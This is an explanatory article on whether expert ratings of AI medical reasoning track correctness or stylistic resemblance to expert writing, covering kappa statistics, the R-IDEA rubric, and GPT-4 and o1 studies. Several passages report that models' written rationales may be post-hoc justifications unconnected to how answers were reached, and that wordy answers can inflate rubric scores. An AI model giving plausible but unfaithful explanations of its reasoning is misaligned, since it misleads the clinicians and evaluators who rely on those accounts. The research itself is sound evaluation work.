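# Expert ratings of AI reasoning: do they measure correctness or resemblance to expert writing?

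## What experts are asked to rate, and how a rating can go wrong

In expert rating of AI reasoning, doctors, lawyers, mathematicians or other specialists read how an AI system justifies an answer and score the justification. The systems are mostly language models, which are programs that generate text. The specialist usually reads a rationale, the explanation a model writes for a reader to accompany its answer. Many models first produce a reasoning trace, a longer working text that may not be written for a reader. The specialist's score, called a reasoning rating, can be a mark on a scale, a preference between two texts, or a total from a rubric, which is a list of criteria that usually carry points. People who use these ratings tend to treat them as a measure of how well the system reasons, but it is an open question whether they measure that or mostly measure how closely the text resembles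 expert writing.

A standard puzzle from medical statistics shows how the two can come apart. One person in 1,000 has a certain disease. A test for it has a sensitivity of 100%, so everyone with the disease tests positive, and a specificity of 95%, so 95% of people without the disease test negative. Someone tests positive. What is the chance that this person has the disease? Here are two invented rationales:

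> The test has a sensitivity of 100%, so it misses no true case, and a specificity of 95%, so only 5% of healthy individuals test positive. A positive result therefore has a 5% probability of being wrong, and the probability of disease is 95%.

> Say 1000 people. 1 has it, test gets that one. Other 999 don't but 5% of them come up positive anyway, so 50ish. 51 positives, 1 real. 1/51, about 2%.

Which answer would an expert score higher? The second is right. The first goes wrong at "therefore", where it confuses 5% of healthy people with 5% of positive results.

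Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, put this question to 553 practitioners in US primary care, most of them physicians. The median answer was 95%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 95% to 100%. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that in an earlier survey at a single hospital, by Arjun Manrai and collaborators, the most common answer was 95% and only six of 25 attending physicians answered correctly. Neither survey asked anyone to grade a rationale, so we can only guess how these doctors would have scored the two above. But a rater who believes the answer is 95% has little reason to mark down the first rationale and a strong reason to fail the second.

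### Grading the answer and grading the steps

Outcome grading scores only whether the final answer is right. It requires ground truth, meaning an answer established independently of the rater's opinion of the text. The ground truth for the puzzle is 2%, and anyone with an answer key could grade the responses. Process grading scores the steps that lead to the answer, which usually requires someone who knows the subject.

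Teachers of medicine have long had to choose whether to test the outcome of a person's reasoning or the process. *Advancing the assessment of clinical reasoning across the health professions* (Gordon, Rencic and colleagues, 2022) recommends that test designers state which of these they assess, or whether they assess both. A test of diagnostic accuracy assesses the outcome, and a test of how a student gathers information assesses the process. The recommendation came out of a frustrating literature review. One study had counted 110 different terms for clinical reasoning and related concepts. In one surgical study, "judgment" meant respect for tissue, which the researchers measured by the force a surgeon applied, while in nursing the word tends to mean the result of a reasoning process. Two studies can therefore both report a "reasoning score" and have measured quite different things.

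Another question in the survey by Morgan and colleagues shows what process grading can add. A 65-year-old man comes in about his osteoarthritis and mentions foul-smelling urine, with no pain. The practitioners' median estimate that he had a urinary tract infection was 20% before any test and 80% after a positive urine culture. The evidence supports at most 1% before and 8.3% after. Outcome grading would only mark the final estimates wrong. The researchers also calculated how much weight each practitioner gave the test result, by dividing the odds of disease after the test by the odds before it. The median ratio was 9.0, the same as the figure from the medical literature. So the typical practitioner weighed the test about correctly but started from an estimate that was far too high, and that fault needs a different correction from misreading the test.

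There are two main reasons to go to this trouble with an AI system. The first is that a right answer can rest on bad reasons. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue on these grounds against evaluating models by final answers alone. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A model can pick "appeal to ignorance" from memory if the definition was in its training text. The same can happen with harder problems if the test questions, or close copies, were in the training data. A model that answers 2% to the puzzle above because the puzzle was in its training data may well fail when the disease affects one person in 50, and nobody could tell that from the correct answer alone.

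The other reason is that some questions have no agreed answer to check against. In medicine, the definitive test is often impractical or unethical. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the example of a cardiac stress test, whose result does not always justify threading a catheter into the patient's heart to confirm it. Lawyers face questions on which courts have split or have not yet ruled. In such cases, experts may be able to grade only the quality of the argument.

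Many cases fall between these and the puzzle, with an answer key that experts wrote. Gordon and colleagues describe this as the usual arrangement in medical examinations, where a group agrees on the "correct" response beforehand. Even the evidence ranges in the survey of practitioners came from a panel of physicians, who reviewed the published studies and settled the figures by consensus. Comparing expert ratings with such a key partly means comparing experts with other experts, so it is a weaker check than arithmetic or a biopsy.

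### Four properties in one score

Suppose a rater gives a rationale four out of five for "quality of reasoning". At least four separate properties could have moved that mark.

Soundness is whether the stated steps are true and support the conclusion. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls its two parts groundedness and validity. For example, a rationale might say that Einstein died in 1965, when he died in 1955. If the question gave the correct date, the step is ungrounded because it contradicts the question. If earlier steps said that he was born in 1879 and died at 76, the step is invalid because it does not follow from them. The polished rationale about the disease test has a true first sentence and fails only on validity.

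Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning. It overlaps with what Lee and Hockenmaier call coherence, and their examples show how it differs from soundness. A solution that says "Next, we add 42 to 16" without explaining where 42 came from is hard to follow. Deleting a line from a correct solution may make the next line puzzling, even though that line still follows from the problem statement. How much a writer may skip is partly a matter of taste. Two teams of annotators disagreed about whether an explanation needed to state that a part of something is present in that thing.

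Faithfulness is whether the written reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. (Some authors use the word for consistency with the question and the earlier steps, which belongs under soundness.) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. It describes a system whose explanations are plausible but not guaranteed to be faithful. One component makes a decision, and a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to justify it. The text may persuade readers without having any connection to how the decision was made.

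A rater who has only the text cannot score faithfulness. Even researchers with access to the model cannot observe its decision process directly, so they have to rely on indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the conclusions from such tests vary across tasks and models. A doctor who is asked to rate whether an explanation shows how the system reached its diagnosis can only guess, probably from the other three properties.

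The last property is resemblance to expert writing in vocabulary, order of topics, layout and placement of hedges. Some evaluation methods reward this resemblance on purpose. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers often measure the plausibility of an explanation by how closely the words a model highlights match the words that human annotators highlighted. A model can score high on this measure even when its prediction is wrong.

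When a person's writing resembles an expert's, that is some evidence of expertise. Someone who writes like a cardiologist usually is one, and has usually learned the medicine along with the style. An examiner who relies on style when marking students will therefore often be right. Style is weaker evidence when a program has learned from a great deal of text by cardiologists, because it can learn to write like them without understanding the subject as well as they do.

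The first rationale about the disease test is easy to follow and sounds like an expert, but its reasoning is unsound. The second is sound and reasonably easy to follow, but looks like rough notes. Readers can't tell from the text whether either is faithful. If both receive a three, readers can't tell why from the score alone.

### How far raters agree

Most studies of reasoning ratings report inter-rater agreement, which is how often, or how closely, two raters give the same score to the same item. The simplest figure is the percentage of items on which they match. That figure flatters the raters, because some matches come from luck. As McHugh recounts, the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out that raters who do not know the correct answer and merely guess will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

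kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved, divided by the maximum they could have achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two raters each grade the same 100 answers as pass or fail:

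| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A passes | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Rater A fails | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 passes and 4 fails, so observed agreement is 88%. If each rater kept the same 90% pass rate but chose which answers to pass at random, both would pass a given answer 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so chance agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33.

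Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest that kappa is often easier to read in terms of disagreement. These raters disagree on 12% of answers and random graders would disagree on 18%, so they disagree two-thirds as often as chance predicts. At least one rater failed 16 of the answers, but both failed only 4 of those. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe measuring agreement on each category separately, which here gives 93% for passes and 40% for fails. If the ratings are meant to catch bad reasoning, the relevant figure is the 40%, which a headline of "88% agreement" hides.

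Kappa depends on the mix of answers as well as on the raters. If each rater had passed 50 answers instead of 90, with the same 12 splits, kappa would have been 0.76. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give an extreme case in which 95% of items belong to one category. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so raters who agree on 90% of items are doing worse than chance. A low kappa can therefore result from careless raters or from a set of answers that were nearly all good or nearly all bad. Kappa also depends on how chance is defined. Some versions treat chance as a fair coin toss for each answer, and these also give 0.76 for the table above.

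For these reasons, Vanbelle and colleagues want studies to report each rater's rate of positive results and say which kappa they used. They also advise against the popular scale that turns kappa into words such as "fair" or "substantial", partly because it leaves out statistical uncertainty. In their worked example, five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67, so agreement could be rather poor or fairly good.

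### Agreement is not correctness

High agreement shows that raters apply the same standard, but not that the standard is right. Artstein and Poesio compare raters to two witnesses of an event, who may share a prejudice and both be wrong. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* (2023) gives the example of people who step on a bathroom scale believing that it measures height. Repeated readings make the result more consistent, but it is still not height. Statisticians call a measurement reliable if it is consistent, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures.

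The five obstetricians show how easily a study can confuse the two. Four of them each call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, while the fifth, obstetrician E, calls 60% abnormal. Without E, average agreement between pairs rises from 73% to 88% and kappa from 0.45 to 0.75. But the example doesn't include how the babies fared, so E could be the only one of the five who reads the recordings correctly, and retraining E or dropping E's ratings could be a mistake.

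Real experts often share errors of this kind. In the survey of primary care practitioners, at least three-quarters answered 95% or higher on the disease-test puzzle, so two picked at random would both answer that high more than half the time. Practitioners also overestimated the chance of disease in realistic cases. For a 45-year-old woman with no special risk factors and a positive mammogram, their median estimate of her chance of having breast cancer was 50%, compared with 3% to 9% in the evidence. Residents, attending physicians, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants all overestimated, so adding a more senior rater would not have exposed the error.

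Agreement is still worth measuring, because it limits how accurate the ratings can be. In the table of 100 answers, the raters split on 12. If each answer deserves either a pass or a fail, one rater is wrong on each split, so they make at least 12 errors between them. Kappa would be 0.33 whether both raters were right on all of the other 88 answers or wrong on all of them.

To find out whether ratings measure correctness or resemblance to expert writing, researchers have to compare them with a different kind of measure. Gordon and colleagues describe reliability as one of several kinds of evidence for validity. Another is how scores relate to a separate measure. They add that evidence supporting one use of a test does not justify using it for something else. For example, evidence that an exam can decide whether medical students pass a pediatrics course would not justify using it to license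 residents for independent practice. By the same logic, a rubric that works on students' case notes needs new evidence before anyone relies on it to rate a language model's notes.

When there is ground truth, a rater's mistakes are either false positives, where the rater accepts a wrong answer or invalid argument, or false negatives, where the rater rejects or marks down a right answer or valid argument. (These terms describe the rater here, not the disease test in the puzzle.) Suppose two raters grade 100 rationales for the puzzle, 50 in the polished style that conclude 95% and 50 in the rough style that correctly conclude 2%. If both raters believe the answer is 95%, they pass the first 50 and fail the rest. Their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, but each rater has graded all 100 rationales wrongly, with 50 false positives and 50 false negatives.

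## Medicine: a score for doctors' written reasoning applied to AI

In 2024 and again in 2026, researchers in Boston reported that an AI model had outscored doctors at clinical reasoning. Both comparisons used Revised-IDEA (R-IDEA), a ten-point rubric designed to give junior doctors feedback on their notes.

### What the ten points reward

After examining a newly admitted patient, a doctor writes a note that ends with an assessment: what the patient probably has, what else it could be, and why. Schaye, Miller and colleagues, in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*, presented R-IDEA in 2021 as a way to score these assessments when the writer is a resident (a doctor training in a specialty) or a fellow (a doctor training further in a subspecialty). The points work as follows:

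| Domain | Points | What earns them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One each for key risk factors, the main complaint, the time course, and medical terms that sum up the problem, such as "monoarticular" |
| Differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the case) | 0–2 | One for a vague or loosely ranked list, two for an explicit list with an explicit ranking |
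| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | One for citing one objective finding, two for citing two or more |
| Explanation of alternatives | 0–2 | The same, for at least one alternative diagnosis |

One point in ten is for vocabulary alone. Word choice can reflect reasoning, because a doctor who turns "my right knee hurts" into "monoarticular" has set aside the diseases that attack many joints at once. But a writer can also learn the word without learning to set those diseases aside.

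A note can earn every R-IDEA point even if its lead diagnosis is wrong. The physicians who developed the rubric did not have the patients' full charts, so they rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They expected a supervisor using R-IDEA in practice to judge both. Anyone who borrows the rubric therefore has to assess accuracy separately.

Raters can score written notes consistently with R-IDEA. In the validation study, three raters scored the same 50 notes with an intraclass correlation of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. New raters needed only a 15-minute introduction. Schaye and colleagues also suggest that three of the four domains, all but the summary, may be easier to score without clinical knowledge of the case. They did not test how R-IDEA scores relate to any other measure of a doctor's ability, because 30 trainees were too few, so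 the study does not show whether doctors who score well also diagnose well.

The trainees averaged 5.75, and only 53% of the 252 notes reached 6, the cut-off for high quality. They did worst on explaining alternatives, averaging 0.49 out of 2. Schaye and colleagues attribute this to learners spending less time on that part of the note, and doubt that it reflects a separate skill. If they are right, trainees lost some points by leaving out sentences to save time, which a language model has no reason to do.

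Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models*, conclude that R-IDEA measures how well a writer documents reasoning in a clinical note. They think it does not assess whether the writer is suitably uncertain or whether the written explanation produced the answer. Such rubrics rely on the assumption that what people write is a meaningful account of how they reasoned. Jiang and colleagues think this assumption was already questionable for human trainees and is much more so for language models.

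### GPT-4 against 39 doctors

Stephanie Cabral, then a resident at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and her colleagues applied R-IDEA to AI in a 2024 research letter in JAMA Internal Medicine. Mitchell (2024) gives the hospital's account in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*. The team recruited 21 attending (fully trained) physicians and 18 residents. Each doctor worked through one of 20 simulated cases, and OpenAI's GPT-4 worked through all 20. Each case had four stages: the complaint and vital signs, further questioning, the physical examination, and test results. The doctor or model wrote an answer at each stage.

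Everyone received the same instructions, which *ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning* (2024) reprints. The instructions called for a summary statement, a prioritized differential diagnosis and a justification, which are nearly the same elements that R-IDEA scores. They also told participants to document their thinking as they would in a real healthcare setting. A doctor who took that literally might write a few short phrases.

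GPT-4's median score was 10, compared with 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents. HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024) gives the spread as 9 to 10 for GPT-4, 6 to 10 for attending physicians and 4 to 9 for residents. These must be the middle half of the scores, since some residents scored 10. The model and the doctors were about equal in diagnostic accuracy, meaning how high the correct diagnosis ranked on the list.

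The researchers also counted answers that contained incorrect reasoning, which R-IDEA leaves out. MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test* reports rates of 13.8% for GPT-4 (11 of 80 answers), 12.5% for attending physicians (10 of 80) and 2.8% for residents (2 of 72). Ranking the groups from lowest to highest error rate exactly reverses their ranking by R-IDEA. GPT-4 and the attending physicians were one answer apart, too small a difference to be meaningful, but the residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores and by far the fewest errors.

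Length may explain part of this, since an answer that justifies six diagnoses has more places to go wrong than an answer that justifies one. But the extra sentences can earn points as well as introduce mistakes, and R-IDEA counts only the points. MDedge reports that GPT-4 had an estimated 99% chance of scoring 8 or more on an answer. If about 79 of its 80 answers scored that high, then so did at least ten of the 11 answers with incorrect reasoning.

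One of the mistakes shows how this can happen. In a case of heart failure, GPT-4 suggested venous insufficiency, in which the leg veins return blood poorly, as an alternative diagnosis. It cited swelling in both legs and distended jugular veins. Venous insufficiency can cause the swelling, but it does not generally distend the neck veins. A rater who takes the rubric literally would give full marks for that domain, because the response offers an alternative diagnosis with two objective findings. If the rater considered whether the second finding fits, they might give one point instead of two, so the clinical error would lower the total score by a tenth at most.

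*ChatGPT-4 is up to clinical reasoning* also prints two answers to the same case, a 21-year-old wrestler with six weeks of worsening pain in one knee. GPT-4 listed six diagnoses, from patellofemoral pain syndrome to early osteoarthritis, and justified each. The doctor wrote "Monoarticular arthropathy", said there was too little information to narrow it down, and mentioned musculoskeletal causes or an infection such as Lyme disease. None of GPT-4's six diagnoses was an infection, and it put Lyme arthritis first only after later stages of the case added a rash, possible exposure to Lyme disease and an inflamed joint. Its first answer would still probably earn more R-IDEA points than the doctor's, which gave no time course and mostly named broad categories. One case proves little, and GPT-4's list was sensible for a wrestler with a sore knee. But the doctor's reluctance to commit was also sensible,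 and R-IDEA gives fewer points for it.

GPT-4 wrote fuller assessments than the doctors, diagnosed about as well, and made reasoning errors about as often as attending physicians. Adam Rodman, who led the work with Cabral, went further than these results support when he told Mitchell that the study showed "real reasoning", perhaps better than people's.

### Seventy-eight perfect scores out of 80

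Many of the same researchers later used these 20 cases to test o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 that works through a problem at length before it answers. Their paper, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in Science in April 2026, by which time newer models had replaced o1-preview. O1-preview earned a perfect ten on 78 of 80 answers, compared with 47 of 80 for GPT-4, 28 of 80 for attending physicians and 16 of 72 for residents.

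In an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), two attending physicians scored o1-preview's 80 answers, and a third settled any differences. The scores for GPT-4 and the doctors came from the earlier 2024 study. The paper describes no blinding for this experiment, and there was little to blind, since every answer being scored came from o1-preview. Raters who expected an impressive model could have been generous without noticing, or they could have been more lenient in general than the earlier study's raters. Mixing in a few dozen of the doctors' old answers would have tested both possibilities.

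allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a critique also posted as a reply on Science's website, objects to historical comparisons of this kind in five of the paper's six experiments. The 2024 version also named wordiness as a limitation, saying that o1-preview's verbosity might have raised its scores. The limitations listed in the Science article do not include this.

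Even with perfect blinding, readers would learn little more about the model from a score this close to the maximum. A better model could gain only two more perfect scores, and a somewhat worse one could do equally well if it kept writing complete summaries and citing two findings per diagnosis. Among the 78 answers with perfect scores, one that weighs the evidence well scores the same as one that barely meets the criteria, and the 2024 results suggest that some answers with mistakes score nearly as high. R-IDEA could separate the trainees in New York because they often left things out, but it can't separate writers who leave nothing out, however much they differ in other ways. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, called the paper's methods exemplary but thought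 that models had saturated these benchmarks.

Brodeur and colleagues do not list a count of incorrect reasoning among the outcomes for these cases. It would have helped here, because it was the measure on which GPT-4 had done worst. They did record how many of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses each answer included at the first stage. These are conditions that threaten life or limb if a doctor overlooks them. The median for o1-preview was 92%, which was not significantly higher than for GPT-4, attending physicians or residents.

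o1-preview's figure is well above those from the 2024 study, in which GPT-4 and the residents each included 67% of these diagnoses and the attending physicians included 50%. But the comparison rests on only 18 answers per group (16 for residents), too few to rule out either a large advantage or none. Differences in R-IDEA scores on the same cases were highly statistically significant, partly because there were four times as many answers and partly because the groups differed in how completely they filled in the expected parts of a note.

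### The ratings on which doctors agreed most

The two R-IDEA raters gave identical scores to 79 of the 80 answers, with a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.89. No other rating in the Science paper came close:

| What the raters scored | Standard they applied | Identical scores | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written assessment, simulated cases | R-IDEA | 79 of 80 (99%) | 0.89 |
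| Management decisions, five cases | Rubric from an expert panel | not given | 0.71 |
| List of diagnoses, published cases | Closeness to the known diagnosis | 120 of 143 (84%) | 0.66 |
| List of diagnoses, emergency patients | Closeness to the final diagnosis | 496 of 911 (54%) | 0.51 |
| Diagnostic reasoning, six unpublished cases | Rubric from an earlier study | not given | 0.42 |
| Next tests to order, published cases | Comparison with the tests actually done | 113 of 130 (87%) | 0.26 |

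The kappas aren't strictly comparable, because the scales have different numbers of steps and the answers varied more in some experiments than in others. Still, their order makes sense. To award points under R-IDEA, a rater mostly has to notice whether the text contains certain things, such as a time course, a ranked list or two findings, and two raters will usually notice the same ones. Judging how close a diagnosis is to the truth takes more medical knowledge and leaves more room for dispute. For example, a diagnosis that names the wrong bacterium might count as nearly right if the treatment is the same, but as a clear miss otherwise. The features that make R-IDEA so reliable also bring it close to a check on documentation style. For the emergency patients, whose results matter most for medical practice, raters gave identical scores barely half the time.

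The R-IDEA kappa also depends on very few answers. Since 78 answers ended with a perfect score and the raters split only once, no more than three answers can have received less than ten from either rater. One more disagreement could lower kappa sharply, as a simplified calculation that counts each score only as ten or below ten shows. If both raters gave 77 answers a ten, both marked down two and they split on one, kappa is 0.79. If they had also split on one of those two, kappa would drop to about 0.49. The published figure is higher because it gives partial credit for near misses. The raters clearly agreed that o1-preview's answers met the criteria, but two or three answers are too few to show whether they would agree about which answers fall short.

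In the test-plan result, by contrast, lopsided scores lowered kappa. Two physicians compared the tests that o1-preview proposed next with those that the patient's own doctors had ordered. They judged 87.5% of the plans exactly right, 11% helpful and 1.5% unhelpful. Their scores matched on 87% of plans, yet kappa was only 0.26, which Brodeur and colleagues attribute to this imbalance. They are right about the arithmetic. If half the plans had been good and half bad, and the physicians had still disagreed on 17 of the 130, kappa would have been about 0.74.

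If each plan is counted only as getting the top mark or missing it, a kappa of 0.26 with 17 splits implies that both raters independently marked down the same plan only about four times. Their ratings are therefore good evidence that most of the plans were fine, but poor evidence about which ones weren't.

The scale also doesn't deduct marks for tests that a patient doesn't need, as allenlimd points out. For a patient with Crohn's disease, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests and consultations, including a bone marrow biopsy, and the raters scored the plan as helpful. The same critique applies to the paper's most quoted comparison, a median of 89% for o1-preview against 34% for physicians using conventional resources on five management cases. One question in that rubric offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary ones, so a long list scores higher than a short,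 well-chosen one. R-IDEA is less open to this problem because it stops awarding points after two findings.

### Real patients, with the prose removed

If o1's advantage came only from writing the way raters like, it should disappear when the raters have no writing to read. Brodeur and colleagues came close to testing this with 76 patients from the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess. They gave the patients' records, as they stood at three points in time, to o1 (the full version of o1-preview), another OpenAI model and two attending physicians. Each listed possible diagnoses. According to the 2024 version of the paper, software then extracted the names of the diagnoses, spelled out abbreviations and cut every list to five entries. Two other physicians, who had established each patient's final diagnosis from the whole record, including follow-up visits, scored the lists without knowing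 who had made them.

| Share of lists with the exact or a very close diagnosis | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After seeing the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

At triage, this means 51 patients for o1, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. The differences were significant at the first two points but not at admission. By then the record contained the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan, which gave o1 and the physicians a good deal of help.

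The blinding mostly held. One rater answered "can't tell" for 94.4% of the lists, and the other for 83.6%. The paper reports the second rater's accuracy as 15.2%. If that is a share of all the lists, as it appears to be, this rater guessed on 16.4% of them and was nearly always right. Some lists evidently still revealed their source, but too few to be an obvious explanation for o1's lead.

This is strong evidence that o1 was good at diagnosis and not merely at writing about it. Rodman similarly concludes in Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the performance is not just an artifact of tidy teaching cases. Other results in the o1 paper support this. On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview's list included the correct diagnosis 78.3% of the time, and on a subset of 101 it beat a group of physicians, both when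 only the first diagnosis counted and when the whole list did. The main reservations concern scope. The emergency comparison involved one hospital and two physicians, and Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey noted in the Science Media Centre roundup that giving a second opinion from a record differs from making decisions about a patient in real time.

However, the raters in the emergency experiment graded outcomes without seeing rationales, so the experiment can't show whether a high R-IDEA score goes with sound reasoning. A capable model might diagnose well and write complete notes without the notes revealing much about the diagnosis. To find out, researchers would need to check whether answers with lower R-IDEA scores are wrong more often, but o1-preview's answers to the simulated cases include almost no lower scores.

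Scores vary somewhat more on harder cases. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 20 complex blood-cancer cases in which the model had to request each piece of information. An AI judge then applied an adapted R-IDEA to the reasoning traces of 17 of the models. Average scores ranged from 6.45 to 9.58, and models with higher averages tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.56. The abstract calls reasoning scores and accuracy "decorrelated", but the paper's own figure contradicts this. The score therefore gives some indication of which models are better, at least when an AI judge assigns it.

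R-IDEA scores were a poor guide to how well the models performed. Ninety-one percent of the traces reached 6, the cut-off for high quality in the New York trainees' notes, while the best model's overall accuracy was 68%. One model, GPT-OSS 120B, averaged 8.90 on R-IDEA but was below the median in accuracy. The models' most common failing was that they stopped requesting results too soon. In the last round they obtained only about a quarter of the available results, and several settled on a diagnosis without looking at the molecular tests that determine treatment. A trace can earn both points for citing two findings that support its lead diagnosis, even if the model never obtained the result that would have changed that diagnosis.

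## Medicine: how well a flawed or flawless rationale predicts the answer

R-IDEA scores a rationale's general quality, but a physician can instead look for mistakes in it. *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* (Savage, Nayak and colleagues, 2024) contains figures that can be used to estimate how likely an answer is to be right when its rationale seems to have no mistakes. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date, but the study's design is still worth copying.

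### Prompts that imitated doctors' methods

The study mainly tested whether models diagnose better when they reason like doctors. The researchers took questions from the US medical licensing exam and removed the answer options, so the models had to name the diagnosis themselves. They used one ordinary prompt for step-by-step deduction and four prompts for methods that doctors use: narrowing down a differential diagnosis, associating symptoms with diseases ("intuitive"), working from physiology ("analytic"), and updating probabilities ("Bayesian"). Every prompt included two worked examples.

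| Prompt | GPT-3.5 correct | GPT-4 correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary step-by-step | 46% | 76% |
| Differential diagnosis | 38% | 78% |
| Intuitive | 48% | 77% |
| Analytic | 40% | 78% |
| Bayesian | 42% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 did significantly worse with the differential-diagnosis and analytic prompts than with the ordinary prompt. None of the differences for GPT-4 was statistically significant. On 300 harder cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, GPT-4 was right 38% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 34% with the differential-diagnosis prompt, which was also not a significant difference. Although GPT-4 could write like a clinician when asked, doing so did not improve its diagnoses.

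Savage and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. GPT-4 may reason so differently from people that human methods don't help it. It may choose an answer first and then justify it in whatever format the prompt specifies. Or it may already have extracted everything it could from the case descriptions. The last reason fits the journal cases poorly, because GPT-4 missed most of the diagnoses there.

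Later work gives some support to the idea that the written reasoning justifies an answer after the fact. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) corrupted the written reasoning of 14 models on medical questions and found that accuracy did not change. Prompting for reasoning also did no better than prompting for the answer alone. If the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, there is little reason to expect reasoning that reads more like a doctor's to improve it.

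One of the worked examples in the Bayesian prompt, which is meant to teach GPT-4 Bayesian reasoning, has the right form but a last step that doesn't support its conclusion. The patient is a man with Dressler syndrome, an inflammation around the heart that can follow a heart attack. The probability of Dressler syndrome starts at 0.01% and rises to 5% and then 10% as the evidence comes in. The next sentence, probably by mistake, gives a probability of 55% for a heart attack instead, and the example then concludes that the man has Dressler syndrome.

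### How often a clean rationale comes with a wrong answer

Two attending physicians then searched the first 100 of GPT-4's differential-diagnosis rationales for false logic and medical inaccuracies. They did not see the exam question, the correct answer or the grade, which matters because a rater who knows that an answer is wrong will look harder for flaws. The physicians found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers.

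In other words, their search worked like a medical test for wrong answers, with a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 82%. As with any such test, what a result means depends on how common the condition is. Take 100 answers from a model that is right 78% of the time, as GPT-4 was with this prompt. Of the 78 right answers, 82% have a clean rationale, which makes 64. Of the 22 wrong answers, 35% do, which makes about 8. A physician who finds no flaw is therefore looking at one of about 72 answers, 8 of which are wrong, or 11%. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives:

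| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers overall | Wrong if the rationale has no flaw | Wrong if it has a flaw |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 97% | 3% | 1% | 10% |
| 78% | 22% | 11% | 50% |
| 38% | 62% | 41% | 85% |

The 38% row uses GPT-4's accuracy on the journal cases and assumes that physicians would find flaws at the same rates there as on the exam questions, which the study did not test. (GPT-4 scored 34% with the differential-diagnosis prompt, which would raise the 41% to 45%.) The 97% row makes the same assumption for OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.2, which reached that accuracy on a British exam for physicians, according to Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*.

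The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A model might write more false statements on cases that are too hard for it, which would make its wrong answers easier to catch. But physicians also know less about rare diseases and might miss more of the false statements.

At 78% accuracy, a clean rationale halves the chance of error. That is useful, but a doctor who acted on every answer with a clean rationale would still be wrong about one time in nine. An answer with a flawed rationale is as likely to be wrong as right, so discarding all such answers would remove 14 right answers along with 14 wrong ones. For the 97% model, nine in ten answers with flawed rationales would be right.

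These estimates rest on a small sample. The percentages in the article are consistent with 17 wrong answers and 83 right ones, with flaws in the rationales for 11 of the 17. The true rate of flawed rationales among wrong answers could plausibly be between 41% and 83%, so the share of clean rationales that come with wrong answers, estimated at 11%, could be between 6% and 17%. The article also reports an average of 0.11 errors per right answer, which is too low if 18% of those rationales contained at least one error. The two figures may count different things. Even if only 11% of right answers had flawed rationales, 10% of clean rationales would still come with wrong answers.

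The researchers withheld the exam question from the physicians to imitate a doctor who reads an AI's account of a patient without examining the patient. A reader in that position can catch false medical claims and bad logic, but not errors in the model's reading of the symptoms or the question.

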